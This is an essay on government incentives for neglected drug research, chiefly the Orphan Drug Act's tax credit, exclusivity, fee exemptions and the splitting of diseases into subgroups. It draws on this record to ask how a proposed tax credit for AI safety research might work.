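# Incentives for neglected drug research and what they imply for subsidizing AI safety research

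## Why some valuable research goes unfunded and how governments pay for it

Since the 1980s, governments have paid drug companies to research rare diseases, tropical diseases, medicines for children and new antibiotics, because this work is valuable to society but earns companies too little. Can the payments that drew companies into neglected drug research also draw them into AI safety research, which is work that makes artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm? *Racing to Safety* (2026), by the legal scholars Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, proposes a US tax credit for AI safety research. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) names the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as its blueprint. That US law gives companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases.

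### Why private returns fall short

A drug company bears most of its costs before it sells anything. It has to find a compound, test it in the laboratory and run years of trials in people. These costs depend very little on how many patients need the drug, so a drug for a disease with few patients may never earn enough to cover them. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the usual justification for rare-disease laws, and adds that trials for a small market can cost more because recruiting patients is harder. In the United States, a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people. The word "orphan" comes from drugs that companies already had but did nothing with, either because they could not patent them or because they expected the trials to cost too much relative to expected sales (Yin, 2006, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation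 or Balkanization?*).

Many people get malaria, but most of them are poor. In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines*, Kremer (2001) estimated that a malaria vaccine would be good value for a developing country's health budget at $41 per person immunized, but that its developer would be unlikely to get more than $2. Poverty explains only part of that gap. Once a company has paid to develop a vaccine, the governments that buy it can use their power as purchasers and regulators to push the price down to the cost of manufacture. And since no small country gains much by paying extra on its own, each leaves the others to pay for the research. According to a count Kremer cites, 1,233 drugs were licensed worldwide between 1975 and 1997. Of these, 13 were for tropical diseases, narrowly defined, and commercial drug companies had developed only four of the 13 specifically for tropical diseases in people.

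New antibiotics sell poorly largely because doctors ought to use them sparingly. Bacteria evolve resistance to widely used antibiotics, so hospitals reserve new ones for infections that older drugs no longer cure. Treatment is also short, and cheap older antibiotics still work for many patients. A new antibiotic, like a fire engine, can be very valuable even when it is rarely used, but its maker earns little because it is paid by the dose.

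Much of the benefit of AI safety research goes to people who have no dealings with the company that pays for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in protection against harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, laboratories collect the rewards of powerful AI while society carries the gravest risks, and laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe.

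In addition, a company that publishes a new way of seeing what goes on inside a model cannot stop its rivals from using it, which Arbel calls the appropriability problem. If the company keeps the method to itself, the public loses the wider benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably supply too little exploratory safety research because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others, which is the standard argument for public research grants.

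Companies have some private reasons to work on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. An agency's reputation suffers when its chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice, so the agencies invest in safety. Competition generally drives them to invest more than would maximize the industry's profit. The developer, however, gains from safety only through the access fees it negotiates, which do not capture the whole benefit, so it may invest too little.

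Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study those risks in a separate paper. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), they find that as more firms join a race to build AI of human level or beyond, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. Both results are theoretical, and neither measures how much any real company underinvests. Together, they suggest that work on rare and very large harms needs a subsidy more than work on everyday chatbot errors does.

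### Approval, patents and exclusivity

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it based on human trials, which normally run in three phases. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reports in *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021) that only about 12% of drugs that enter trials are approved. Estimates of the average cost per new drug range from less than $1 billion to more than $2 billion, including spending on failed drugs and the return the money could have earned elsewhere. Development often takes a decade or more, during which the drug earns nothing.

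Two kinds of protection help the company recover its money. The first is a patent, which lets an inventor exclude others for 20 years from the date of filing, according to *Orphan Drugs in the U.S.* by the nonprofit National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD). A company that files at the start of 12 years of development has about 8 years of patent left when sales begin, unless the patent is extended. The second is regulatory exclusivity, a period in which the FDA may not approve certain competing drugs. It starts only at approval and does not depend on a patent. The FDA's *How can I better understand patents and exclusivity?* lists seven years for an orphan drug, five for a new chemical, and six months added to existing protection under the pediatric rules.

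Exclusivity can run at the same time as a patent, so it is worth most to a drug whose patent is weak or close to expiring. Seven years of exclusivity add nothing if a solid patent has eight years left, but they add four years of protection if the patent has three left. Orphan exclusivity is also narrow, as Yin points out, because it only keeps rivals from selling the same drug for the same rare disease. The company can charge more while protection lasts, so patients, insurers and public health programs pay for this incentive through higher drug prices.

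### The investment condition

Whether a company takes up a project comes down to one comparison. Let *p* be the chance of success, *R* the revenue after manufacturing costs if the project succeeds, and *C* the cost of the research. The company goes ahead if

*pR* − *C* > 0.

Adams (2025), in *CBO's Model of Drug Development*, sets out a fuller version, which the CBO uses to estimate how proposed laws would change the number of new drugs. There the company decides afresh before each phase of trials. Before phase III it asks whether *p*₃*R* > *C*₃, where *C*₃ is the cost of that phase alone. Before phase II it has to look ahead, and asks whether

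*p*₂ × E[max(*p*₃*R* − *C*₃, 0)] > *C*₂.

E stands for the expected value, and the "max" reflects the company's option to stop before phase III, and spend nothing more, if that phase looks likely to lose money. Money already spent does not enter the calculation, so a drug that has come through phase II usually needs less help to continue than one that no patient has yet taken.

Governments can change this comparison with push or pull incentives. Push incentives pay for research whatever its outcome, which lowers *C*. Pull incentives pay only when research yields an approved or otherwise accepted product, which raises *R*.

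| Instrument | Type | Effect on the investment condition |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Push | Lowers *C*; for basic science it may also raise *p* |
| Tax credit | Push | Lowers *C* by a fixed share, if the company owes enough tax |
| Longer exclusivity | Pull | Raises *R* by keeping competitors out |
| Priority review voucher: a right to a faster FDA review of another drug, which the holder can usually sell | Pull | Adds the value of the voucher to *R* |
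| Commitment to buy | Pull | Raises *R* by promising a paying customer |
| Delinked payment: a payment for having a drug available, however little of it doctors use | Pull | Replaces some or all of the sales revenue in *R* |

Take an invented drug with *p* = 0.1, *R* = $1,500 million and *C* = $200 million, and ignore discounting, the adjustment for the fact that later money is worth less. Expected revenue is $150 million, so the project loses $50 million on average and the company drops it. A tax credit of 25% on all costs pays $50 million and brings the project to exactly zero, where the company can just afford to go ahead. (The US orphan credit has had the same rate since 2017 but applies to clinical trial expenses, so it would do somewhat less.)

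A voucher worth $150 million, three times the credit, adds only $15 million to the project's expected value, because the company receives it only on approval, which happens one time in ten. That leaves the project $35 million short. Closing the gap would take a reward of $500 million, which has an expected public cost of $50 million, the same as the credit. The government pays the credit for every attempt, including the nine in ten that fail, but pays the $500 million only when a drug is approved.

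Suppose a second project differs from the first only in its revenue, which is $3,000 million. It is worth $100 million to the company without any help, so the company would do the research anyway, and the extra $50 million from the credit is a windfall. Economists call such a project inframarginal. Research is additional if companies would not have done it without the incentive, as with the first project.

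If the credit covers both projects and breaking even is enough for the first to go ahead, the government spends $100 million for a one-in-ten chance of an additional drug. This is $1 billion per additional drug, twice what it would cost without the windfall. A $500 million reward paid only for success has the same expected cost if it is open to both projects. The $150 million voucher is the worst option because the first project still does not go ahead, and the $15 million that the second collects on average is all windfall.

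Governments have trouble telling the two kinds of project apart because the company knows *p*, *R* and *C* better than they do. The Orphan Drug Act at first covered only drugs whose expected US sales would not recover their costs, which is close to the investment condition. Companies found this hard and expensive to prove, so in 1984 Congress substituted the limit of 200,000 patients. The number of patients is much easier to check, but a drug for 50,000 patients can still recover its costs if the price is high enough. Eyal-Cohen, one of the people behind the AI credit, is well aware of this problem. Her papers in progress, listed under the name Eyal (2026), include *Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall*.

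### Choosing between push and pull

A grant that covers the whole cost sets *C* to zero, so a company can gain from pursuing any project with even the slightest chance of success. Researchers who apply for such grants have reason to exaggerate their prospects, and the officials who award the money know less about those prospects than they do. Kremer therefore prefers pull incentives for the later, applied stages of vaccine work, because a company that gets nothing for failure will choose projects with a reasonable chance of success and concentrate on a usable product. He favors grants for basic research because other scientists need the results quickly. Researchers on grants want to publish, while those who could win a large reward may prefer to withhold their results from rivals.

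According to Yin, push incentives are difficult because the government can observe the spending a company reports but not the effort behind it. The company may therefore claim the subsidy and put its real effort into more lucrative projects. It may also engage in relabeling, describing existing or planned work so that it qualifies without changing the work.

Tax credits also have weaknesses. Jake Taylor, in the Belfer Center's *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* (2021), argues that the general US research credit rarely determines whether long-term research is worth pursuing, and that startups without revenue have no tax bill to set it against. Arbel accepts that large AI companies, like large drug companies, do not lack money. He argues that the orphan drug credit worked by changing where companies spent their next dollar, and that a safety credit would likewise change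 where AI companies assign their next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

That argument fits the investment condition, but forgone returns complicate it. The CBO counts them as part of the cost of a drug, and for an AI company the forgone return on a scarce team could be very large. Suppose a team costs $10 million and its safety work is worth $8 million to the company. A 25% credit turns a $2 million loss into a $0.5 million gain. If the same team could earn $20 million after costs on a commercial model, the company will still put it there. This is an inference from the drug model, not a finding about AI companies, but it affects how large a safety credit would have to be.

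Pull incentives avoid the problem of unseen effort, but they need an event that triggers payment. For drugs, FDA approval works well enough. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft of the AI proposal, reports that it acknowledges AI safety has no such clear regulatory endpoint.

### How to judge an incentive

The first question about any of these payments is how much additional research it produced, which a rise in spending or applications is not enough to show. Yin warns that reported research budgets mix real innovation with marginal changes and with old compounds that companies revive once a subsidy makes them profitable. A better test compares projects that qualify with similar ones that do not, before and after the law changes. Windfalls are the payments that bought no additional research.

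The cost of an incentive has to include more than the government's share. A tax credit reduces government revenue, while exclusivity raises drug prices and, as Bagley and colleagues point out, can leave some patients without a drug that competition would have made affordable. Finally, the result has to be useful. The CBO cautions that a count of new drugs doesn't measure how much better they are than existing treatments or how many people they help. The same caution would apply to an AI safety subsidy that produced many papers but no change in the systems that companies release.

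## The Orphan Drug Act: which provisions produced new drugs

The Orphan Drug Act combined a tax credit for clinical trials, a period of regulatory exclusivity and a program of research grants. The law that sets the FDA's user fees exempts orphan drugs from them. Because a drug that qualifies for one of these benefits usually qualifies for the others, it is hard to tell which of them caused a rise in research on rare diseases, or whether something else did.

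The FDA approved 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before 1983 and, according to Bagley and colleagues, 274 between 2006 and 2015. Mikami's history of the law, *Orphans in the Market* (2017), describes such counts as the most common measure of its success. But drug prices, health insurance and genetics also changed a great deal over those years.

### From designation to approval

A company first asks the FDA's Office of Orphan Products Development for an orphan designation, the agency's finding, made before approval, that a drug is for a rare disease. The company must supply evidence that fewer than 200,000 Americans have the disease. It can also get the FDA's advice on designing its trials.

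After a drug receives orphan designation for a disease, the company can claim a tax credit for a share of its clinical trial spending until the FDA approves the drug for that disease. The share was 50% through 2017 and has been 25% since. Laboratory work does not count. Love (2026) explains in *Proposals for Reforms* that foreign trials count only if the United States has too few patients for a reliable test. James Love runs Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for wider access to medicines.

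At first the credit could not exceed the company's tax bill for the year. Congress later let companies carry unused credit over to other years, and in 1997 it made the credit permanent, according to an archived FDA page. A startup without profits still can't use the credit until it owes tax.

The credit is also worth less than it may seem. *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*, a review, puts the combined tax saving from the original credit and the ordinary deduction at about 70% of trial costs, but any profitable company could already take the deduction. At a 40% tax rate, a dollar spent on trials cost such a company 60 cents after tax without the credit and 30 cents with it. The company also pays 40 cents in tax on every dollar the drug earns, so a 50% credit has the same effect as halving the cost of trials, whatever the tax rate.

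When the trials succeed, the company applies for approval. It pays no application fee. For other drugs with clinical data, that fee is $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Approval ends the credit and starts seven years of exclusivity. Companies with less than $50 million in worldwide revenue also don't pay the annual fee of about $400,000 for keeping an orphan drug on the market.

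Love counts 8,193 designations up to August 15, 2026, and 1,437 of them (17.5%) ended in approval. That share understates the chance of approval, because many designations are recent and the median wait from designation to approval has been 4.7 years. Approvals in 2025 equaled 27.7% of the designations made six years earlier.

### Why Congress replaced the profitability test

The Act originally covered only drugs whose US sales could not be expected to repay their cost. This test failed because the FDA could not apply it. Mikami explains that companies did not normally tell the agency what a drug would cost to develop or what they would charge for it, so its staff could not check a claim of expected losses. Companies also had to forecast prices, sales and trial costs years ahead, before they knew whether they would get the credit, and few of them responded to the incentive.

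Marion Finkel, the first director of the orphan products office, had proposed counting patients instead, with a limit of 100,000. During a break in a meeting, Abbey Meyers, who represented patients, privately asked her to raise it to 200,000. The lower limit would have excluded at least Tourette syndrome, multiple sclerosis and narcolepsy. Congress adopted the 200,000 limit in 1984, so companies could tell before they invested whether they would get the credit. The inspector general of the US health department later called the limit arbitrary.

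A drug for a more common disease can still qualify under the old test if its maker has no reasonable expectation of recovering the cost from US sales, according to *The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulatory response*, a review of policy on tropical diseases.

Two other parts of the Act worked poorly at first. The Reagan administration did not budget for the grants in 1983 or 1984, so the FDA had little money to give out. Exclusivity covered only drugs that companies could not patent. Congress extended it to patentable drugs in 1985, after the FDA reported that some companies held patents that would expire before or soon after approval.

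### The rise in clinical trials after 1984

The best evidence on the Act's early effect is Yin's comparison of rare diseases with slightly more common ones. He started from a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases that NORD, the rare-disease organization, published shortly after the Act passed. The list hardly changed afterwards, so it leaves out diseases that companies later defined by subdividing more common ones. Throughout the study, 1,023 of the listed diseases stayed below 200,000 patients and 148 stayed above. Yin used two industry publications that track drugs in development to record when each new trial for these diseases began, from 1981 to 1994. He counted trials because they reflect a company's decision at the time, whereas approvals reflect decisions made many years earlier.

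His method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in trials for the more common diseases from the change for the rare ones. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a good year for drug companies. In the 2006 working paper, the estimated coefficient is 0.52. Because the model is exponential, this means that the Act increased the flow of new trials for rare diseases by 68% (e^0.52 ≈ 1.68).

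That figure is an average for 1984 through 1994. If it is right, companies would have started about 60% of the rare-disease trials in those years (100 of every 168) even without the Act.

The effect also shrank over time. In the first three years, new trials ran 182% above what Yin's model predicts without the Act, so companies would have started only about 35% of those trials anyway. In later years the effect was less than half as large. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, the flow of trials doubled at first and then fell back sharply. For those with between 100,000 and 200,000, the initial effect was larger and declined by only about 30%. The published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), also reports a lasting increase for the more common rare diseases but only a one-time addition to the stock of drugs for the rarest.

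Yin attributes the early burst to companies taking up drugs that already existed. Mikami's history supports him. Melvin Van Woert, a researcher at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, had an effective treatment for a rare neurological symptom, but he had to prepare it in his own laboratory because nobody made it commercially. Many of the first drugs to benefit from the Act likewise already had some evidence of safety and effectiveness. Much of the money needed to develop them had already been spent, so a tax credit on the remaining trials could easily persuade a company to go ahead. Once companies ran out of such drugs, they had to develop new ones from scratch.

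A little algebra shows why a credit then does less for the rarest diseases. Let *N* be the number of patients who take the drug, *m* what the company earns from each, *s* the share of development cost that goes to trials and *c* the rate of the credit. With *p* and *C* again standing for the chance of success and the cost of the research, the company breaks even at

*N* = (1 − *cs*)*C* / (*pm*).

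Trials make up about two-thirds of development cost, according to the estimate Yin uses. So if a drug needs 30,000 patients to break even without a credit, it needs 20,000 with a 50% credit and 25,000 with a 25% credit. Neither credit is enough for a disease with 2,000 patients. Of the 1,023 rare diseases in Yin's data, 61 had at least one new trial in the three years before 1984. In the next eleven years, 226 had at least one, and nearly four in five had none.

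Yin also looked at six diseases that lost orphan status when their patient numbers passed 200,000. New trials for them then fell by about 30%. This is a useful check because each disease crossed the line in a different year, but six is a small sample, and some of the lost trials moved to narrower versions of the same diseases.

The 68% estimate is uncertain. Yin had only three years of data from before the Act, and trials for rare diseases were already rising steeply then. He infers that companies were not holding back trials until the Act passed, but if rare diseases were already gaining on more common ones, the estimate includes some growth that the Act did not cause. Companies may also have moved money from the comparison diseases to the rare ones, which would inflate the estimate. The Act's estimated effects on the smaller and larger rare diseases differ, but the difference is not statistically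 significant.

### Credit or exclusivity?

Yin's comparison cannot separate the effect of the tax credit from that of the other benefits, because a disease below the prevalence limit gets all of them at once. He attributes the result to the credit, arguing that most orphan drugs can be patented, so market exclusivity adds little.

A later study by Ameet Sarpatwari and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing how long each drug's patents and exclusivity lasted. Exclusivity outlasted every patent for 50% of orphan drugs approved from 1985 through 1994. According to Bagley and colleagues, that share fell to 35% for drugs approved in the next ten years and to 18% for those approved from 2005 through 2014. Brennan (2018) reports in *Market Exclusivity is not What Attracts Orphan Drug Investment, Research Finds* that the Act supplied 17% of the drugs' total time without competition over the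 whole period.

Given these figures, exclusivity is a poor explanation for the recent growth in approvals, because it mattered for fewer drugs as approvals rose. But in the years Yin studied, half of the new orphan drugs did get some protection that their patents would not have given them, so exclusivity could account for part of his 68%.

The timing, however, favors the tax credit as the explanation. New trials for rare diseases rose noticeably from 1984, when the FDA had little grant money and exclusivity still excluded patentable drugs. The credit was the only large benefit available that year to a company with a patentable drug. This evidence is circumstantial, since companies may have expected Congress to widen exclusivity, but the credit fits the rise in trials better than any other provision does.

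Counting patents can also understate or overstate the value of exclusivity. Bagley and colleagues point out that many of the later patents may be secondary ones that would not stop a determined rival, in which case the 18% figure understates its value. But many orphan drugs never attract a generic competitor because the market is too small, and for those drugs exclusivity adds nothing even if it outlasts every patent. Sarpatwari and colleagues advised policymakers to be cautious about copying orphan exclusivity in other programs.

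### The 2026 dispute over fees

The fee exemption is the smallest of the benefits, but it became the most disputed in 2026. A company can get a drug approved for a rare disease without paying the application fee, then add a common disease to the drug's approved uses, again without paying. In January the FDA proposed to charge for that later step. The agency argued that this would be fairer because other companies pay more to make up the difference. According to FDA minutes (2026), companies add a common disease this way about 2.5 times a year, and only 17 of 2,781 annual program fees involve an orphan exemption for a drug that also has a common use.

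Patient groups worried about any weakening of the incentives. In *Rare Disease Month Developments, Part 2*, Valentine, Koblitz and Tobolowsky (2026) defended the exemption from the annual fee, arguing that it encourages small companies to develop a drug for the rare disease first. Companies that begin with the common disease have less reason to add the rare one later. Once generics are on sale for the common disease, doctors can prescribe them for the rare disease too, so exclusivity for the rare disease protects very little.

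That argument about the order of development is plausible, but it holds only if a fee of a few hundred thousand dollars a year would sway a company's choice. At a meeting on March 5, the FDA doubted that even an application fee would stop a company from adding a disease, while industry representatives said the fee could discourage research. Five days later, industry negotiators offered to accept half the fee.

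The FDA's August proposal adopts this compromise. A company would pay half the full fee for the first common disease it adds, and the exemption from annual fees would cover only drugs approved solely for rare diseases (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). Both main industry associations supported the wider agreement (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026). Congress still has to pass the change, and the current fee law expires in September 2027.

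At fiscal 2027 rates and using the FDA's case counts, the two changes would raise roughly $13 million a year, while the tax credit costs about $2 billion. A company pays an application fee only if its drug gets through trials, so the fee matters even less when the company decides whether to start.

### Growth from prices, insurance and genetics

Orphan drugs rose from 26% of new US drug approvals in 2001–2005 to 42% in 2010–2019 and 53% in 2020–2025, by Love's count. The main incentives did not become more generous in the 2000s. The tax credit stayed at 50% until the end of 2017, and exclusivity stayed at seven years. These incentives don't explain the rise by themselves, so something else must have made rare diseases more attractive to companies.

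Price is the most obvious candidate. The average list price of an orphan drug in 2014 was $118,820 per patient per year, against $23,331 for other drugs, according to Brennan's report of the Sarpatwari study. Bagley and colleagues found in claims data from a large US health plan that orphan drugs' share of spending on brand-name drugs rose from 7.3% in 1995–2005 to 20.6% in 2006–2016. Neither comparison accounts for manufacturers' confidential rebates to insurers, so the true gap may be different.

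In the break-even formula, *m* matters far more than *c*. The original credit cut the number of patients a drug needed by a third. If the company earns ten times as much from each patient, the number falls by 90%, and the drug that needed 30,000 patients needs 3,000. For example, Kalydeco treats people with a mutation found in only 4% to 5% of cystic fibrosis patients. The United States has about 30,000 cystic fibrosis patients in total, yet the drug's maker reported $700 million in revenue from it in 2016.

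Insurers pay such prices partly because they have no cheaper alternative to offer. Refusing to cover the only treatment for a child with a fatal disease is politically very hard, and with so few patients the total bill stays manageable. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 increased demand by extending insurance to more people. It also ended annual and lifetime limits on benefits, which patients on very expensive drugs would otherwise have reached.

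Advances in genetics gave researchers more potential orphan drug projects. The FDA granted fewer than 100 orphan designations a year until 2003, when scientists completed the Human Genome Project. By the late 2010s, it was granting several hundred a year. Researchers could now use biomarkers, measurable signs such as a particular mutation, to find the patients most likely to respond to a drug. About 16% of orphan approvals between 2009 and 2015 were for groups of patients defined by biomarkers. Part of the increase therefore reflects narrower definitions of disease, including the division of common diseases into subgroups.

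Public research and foreign laws also make it harder to tell which provisions produced new drugs. The US government spent $1.3 billion on rare-disease research in 1987, more than half of it on rare cancers. The European Union passed an orphan drug law in 2000 with ten years of exclusivity, so a company could collect incentives for the same drug in both the US and the EU.

The Act may still have been working, since a fixed subsidy can bring in more projects when scientific advances leave more of them close to breaking even. Bagley and colleagues accept that companies would develop fewer orphan drugs without special treatment. But they conclude that the Act now matters less for whether a drug gets developed at all, and note that researchers have struggled to separate its effect from changes in the market. The early rise in trials is reasonable evidence that the Act had an effect, but the much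 larger number of approvals since 2003 is weak evidence.

### The credit cut of 2018

Congress created something close to an experiment when it halved the credit. The House had wanted to abolish it and the Senate to lower it to 27.5%. The final rate of 25% was projected to save $32.5 billion over ten years, according to RAPS's *Senate House agree to cut orphan drug research*. In the break-even example, the cut raises the number of patients a drug needs from 20,000 to 25,000. If many projects are close to breaking even, research should fall visibly.

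An opinion piece in the trade magazine MM+M cited a 2015 forecast that removing the credit entirely would cut both investment in orphan drugs and the number of new treatments by a third. But Sarpatwari told Brennan that halving it would probably make little difference, because orphan drugs cost less to develop, reach the market sooner and sell for more.

The only direct test is Yang's (2022) master's thesis at Emory University, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline*, which used the same kind of before-and-after comparison as Yin. She found fewer orphan drug candidates in development after the cut, but the difference was not statistically significant. Her sample was small and the period short, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. The 2017 law also cut corporate taxes generally, which may have hidden some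 of the credit cut's effect.

Later counts are inconclusive. According to Love, the FDA granted 510 designations in 2017 and 400 in 2025, a fall of 22%. But in 2022 Congress gave Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, the power to negotiate some drug prices, and exempted an orphan drug only if it was designated for a single rare disease. Until Congress relaxed that rule in 2025, a company could lose the exemption just by obtaining a second designation, which would have been reason enough to request fewer.

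### What the credit costs

The Treasury estimates that the credit cost $14.7 billion from fiscal 2018 through 2025. Love reports that in those years the FDA approved 710 orphan indications (specific uses of a drug for a rare disease) and 209 new drugs whose first approval was for such a use. That is $20.7 million in credits per approved indication.

Love uses the same figures to estimate roughly what companies spent. The credit was 25% of qualifying trial costs, so dividing the total by 0.25 gives $58.8 billion in claimed spending, or $82.9 million per approved indication. This includes spending on failed trials, because companies claim the credit for those too.

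The figure is well below the usual estimates of what a new drug costs. The most widely cited study, by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, put trial costs at $1.395 billion per new drug after allowing for failures. But only two of the 106 drugs in its sample were first approved for a rare disease. Because one drug can have several orphan indications, the claimed spending can also be divided by the 209 new drugs, which gives $281.5 million each. That is still only about a fifth of the DiMasi figure, even though it includes the cost of testing older drugs for new uses.

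Love's division leaves out a good deal:

- spending before designation and after approval;
- most foreign trials, and trials that governments or charities paid for;
- laboratory research and corporate overhead.

It also mixes different years. Drugs approved in 2018 had mostly gone through trials while the credit was still 50%, and much of the spending in 2025 was for drugs that the FDA had not yet ruled on. Some companies may have used credits carried forward from when the rate was 50%, and dividing those by 0.25 gives twice the actual spending. The calculation understates spending by startups that owe no tax, because their trials cost the Treasury nothing until the companies make a profit.

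Even the Treasury's total is uncertain. Its forecast for fiscal 2025 fell from $3.99 billion in one budget to $1.96 billion four budgets later. Outsiders cannot check the figures against individual drugs, since the government does not publish who claims the credit. The Senate considered requiring disclosure in 2017, but the industry lobbied against the requirement, and later versions of the bill omitted it.

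The $20.7 million is an average over all approved indications, including those that companies would have pursued anyway. If 40% were additional, the share that Yin's estimate implies for trials in the 1980s and early 1990s, the credit cost about $51 million per additional indication. If only 10% were additional, it cost $207 million. Nobody has measured the share since the credit was halved, but the rise in prices suggests that it is lower than in Yin's period.

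Love would replace the credit with a fund of about $4 billion a year, nearly twice what the credit costs now. Companies would apply to the fund for money to run trials, and drugs with low expected returns would get larger subsidies. In exchange, companies would agree to cut the price or give up some exclusivity once sales passed a set level.

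## How companies split diseases and how blockbusters gained orphan benefits

The average of $20.7 million in tax credits per approved use covers very different drugs. Some treat a few thousand people with an inherited disease, while others bring in billions of dollars a year. A profitable drug can get orphan benefits in several ways, some more wasteful than others.

A company can divide the patients with a common disease into groups and seek approval for a group of fewer than 200,000, which is called splitting or "salami slicing". It can also add a rare disease to the approved uses of a drug that already sells widely for a common one. Bagley and colleagues call a drug with both kinds of use a mixed orphan drug. Finally, a company can develop a pure orphan drug, which has only rare uses, and charge enough for it to become a blockbuster.

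All three can still produce useful knowledge. A pure orphan blockbuster may be a medical advance even if its maker needed no subsidy. Trials of an added use are valuable if doctors learn something from them. Splitting a disease is useful only when the chosen patients respond to the drug differently from other patients with the disease.

### Why splitting pays just above the limit

Once the FDA approves a drug, doctors may prescribe it for any disease, including ones not on its label. Companies cannot legally advertise these off-label uses, and insurers sometimes refuse to pay for them. A company that seeks approval for only some of the patients with a disease therefore gains the tax credit but loses some sales to the other patients.

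Yin built a model of this choice. His condition for splitting to pay can be rearranged as

credit > (1 − *λ*) × *P* × (*N* − 200,000),

where *N* is the number of patients who could use the drug, *P* is the price per patient and *λ* is the fraction of off-label revenue that the company manages to keep. Suppose the credit is worth $50 million, the price is $1,000 and the company loses 20% of its off-label revenue. Splitting then costs $200 for each patient beyond the first 200,000, so it pays for any common disease with fewer than 450,000 patients. For a disease with 2 million patients, it would cost $360 million in lost sales to gain the same $50 million. If the company lost no off-label sales at all, it would pay to split every common disease, however large.

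A company working on a disease that is already rare gets the credit without splitting it. If the company still develops a drug for a subgroup, it probably has a medical reason. Yin could therefore look for abuse by checking whether splitting was concentrated among diseases slightly too common to qualify.

Yin's example is Spheramine, a treatment that the FDA designated as an orphan drug for late-stage Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's is not rare, but fewer than 200,000 Americans had it at that stage. Yin has no evidence that the maker, Titan Pharmaceuticals, planned to sell the drug to other Parkinson's patients. He uses the case to show that a company might know its drug would help patients outside the designated group when the FDA does not.

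### Evidence from trials and prescriptions

By June 2003 the FDA had granted 1,228 orphan designations. About 40% were for subgroups of the diseases on NORD's list, and 286 were for subgroups of common diseases.

Yin counted new trials for such subgroups and found the pattern his model predicts. From 1984 to 1994, the share of a disease's trials aimed at a qualifying subgroup rose steeply with the number of patients around the 200,000 limit, then declined steadily above 500,000. After the Act, subgroup trials for the 50 diseases with between 200,000 and 500,000 patients increased by 462% relative to trials for the 98 more common diseases' subgroups.

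Someone at one of Yin's seminars suggested an innocent explanation. If a natural subgroup makes up a fifth of the patients with each disease, it will fall under the limit only when the whole disease has fewer than a million patients. Larger diseases would then have fewer qualifying subgroups, even if no company was trying to exploit the law. Yin replied that researchers should find it easier to identify rare subgroups in a larger disease, which would tend to give larger diseases more qualifying subgroups.

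The six diseases that lost orphan status provide better evidence. As trials for the whole diseases fell, trials for their qualifying subgroups rose by 285%. Once multiple sclerosis passed 200,000 patients, a company could get the credit only by testing a drug for a subgroup, though the disease's biology had not changed. But when Yin compared common diseases with rare ones directly, he found no statistically significant difference in how much splitting increased.

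Yin also checked whether drugs approved for part of a common disease reached more patients than their labels implied. He used 2002 prescription figures from a national survey of doctors' practices. After adjusting for the size of each drug's approved population, he found that drugs for subgroups of common diseases were prescribed 319% more often than drugs for traditional rare diseases. The survey did not reliably show which prescriptions were off-label, so he had to use each drug's total prescriptions, and more than half of the orphan drugs did not appear in the survey.

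High off-label use does not prove that a company planned it. Doctors prescribed the lidocaine patch, first approved for nerve pain after shingles, for other purposes 82.3% of the time, according to a study that Bagley and colleagues cite. If its maker expected those sales from the start, it may not have needed the subsidy. If doctors discovered the other uses later, the extra profit did not affect the decision to develop the patch. Regulators cannot tell these cases apart without seeing the company's internal forecasts.

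### How much of the Act's effect was artificial

In the 2006 working paper, Yin estimates that 25% of the trials generated by the Act (not of all orphan drug trials) were for artificially divided diseases. At least 10 of those 25 percentage points are relabeled trials, which companies would have run anyway for the whole disease. The other 15 points are new trials that, in Yin's view, did not deserve a subsidy because the drugs had large markets.

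He compared the trials lost for whole diseases with those gained for their subgroups, and counted the smaller number as relabeling. He found no measurable loss for diseases that had been common throughout, so he estimated no relabeling among them. The entire 10% therefore comes from the six diseases that changed status. AIDS accounted for 25 of the 32 new trials for those six in 1990, so the estimate may depend heavily on one unusual epidemic.

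Yin later divided this work between two articles. The abstract of the 2008 article discussed earlier covers trials for rare diseases but does not mention splitting, which Yin returned to in *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (2009). Economists who cite the 2009 article give its figure as up to 10% of orphan drug innovations, whereas in the working paper 10% is a minimum for relabeling alone. The 25% figure is best read as a preliminary estimate for the Act's first decade.

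### When the subgroup is real

The working paper also contains evidence in favor of narrower disease definitions. Trials for subgroups of common diseases began to rise as soon as the credit became available, from 2 in 1983 to 7 in 1984 and 14 in 1987. Trials for subgroups of diseases that were already rare never exceeded 4 a year until 1990, when they jumped to 14. Yin attributes the delay to the time researchers needed to identify real subtypes and develop drugs for them. Extrapolating from his trial results to the 240 orphan drugs approved by then, he attributes about 60 to artificial splitting and another 60 to better targeting.

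Drugs approved for part of a common disease were also 32% less likely to contain a new active molecule than drugs for traditional rare diseases. The FDA less often gave them priority review, which it reserves for drugs that may be much better than existing treatments. Drugs for subgroups of rare diseases were just as likely to contain a new active molecule as other orphan drugs.

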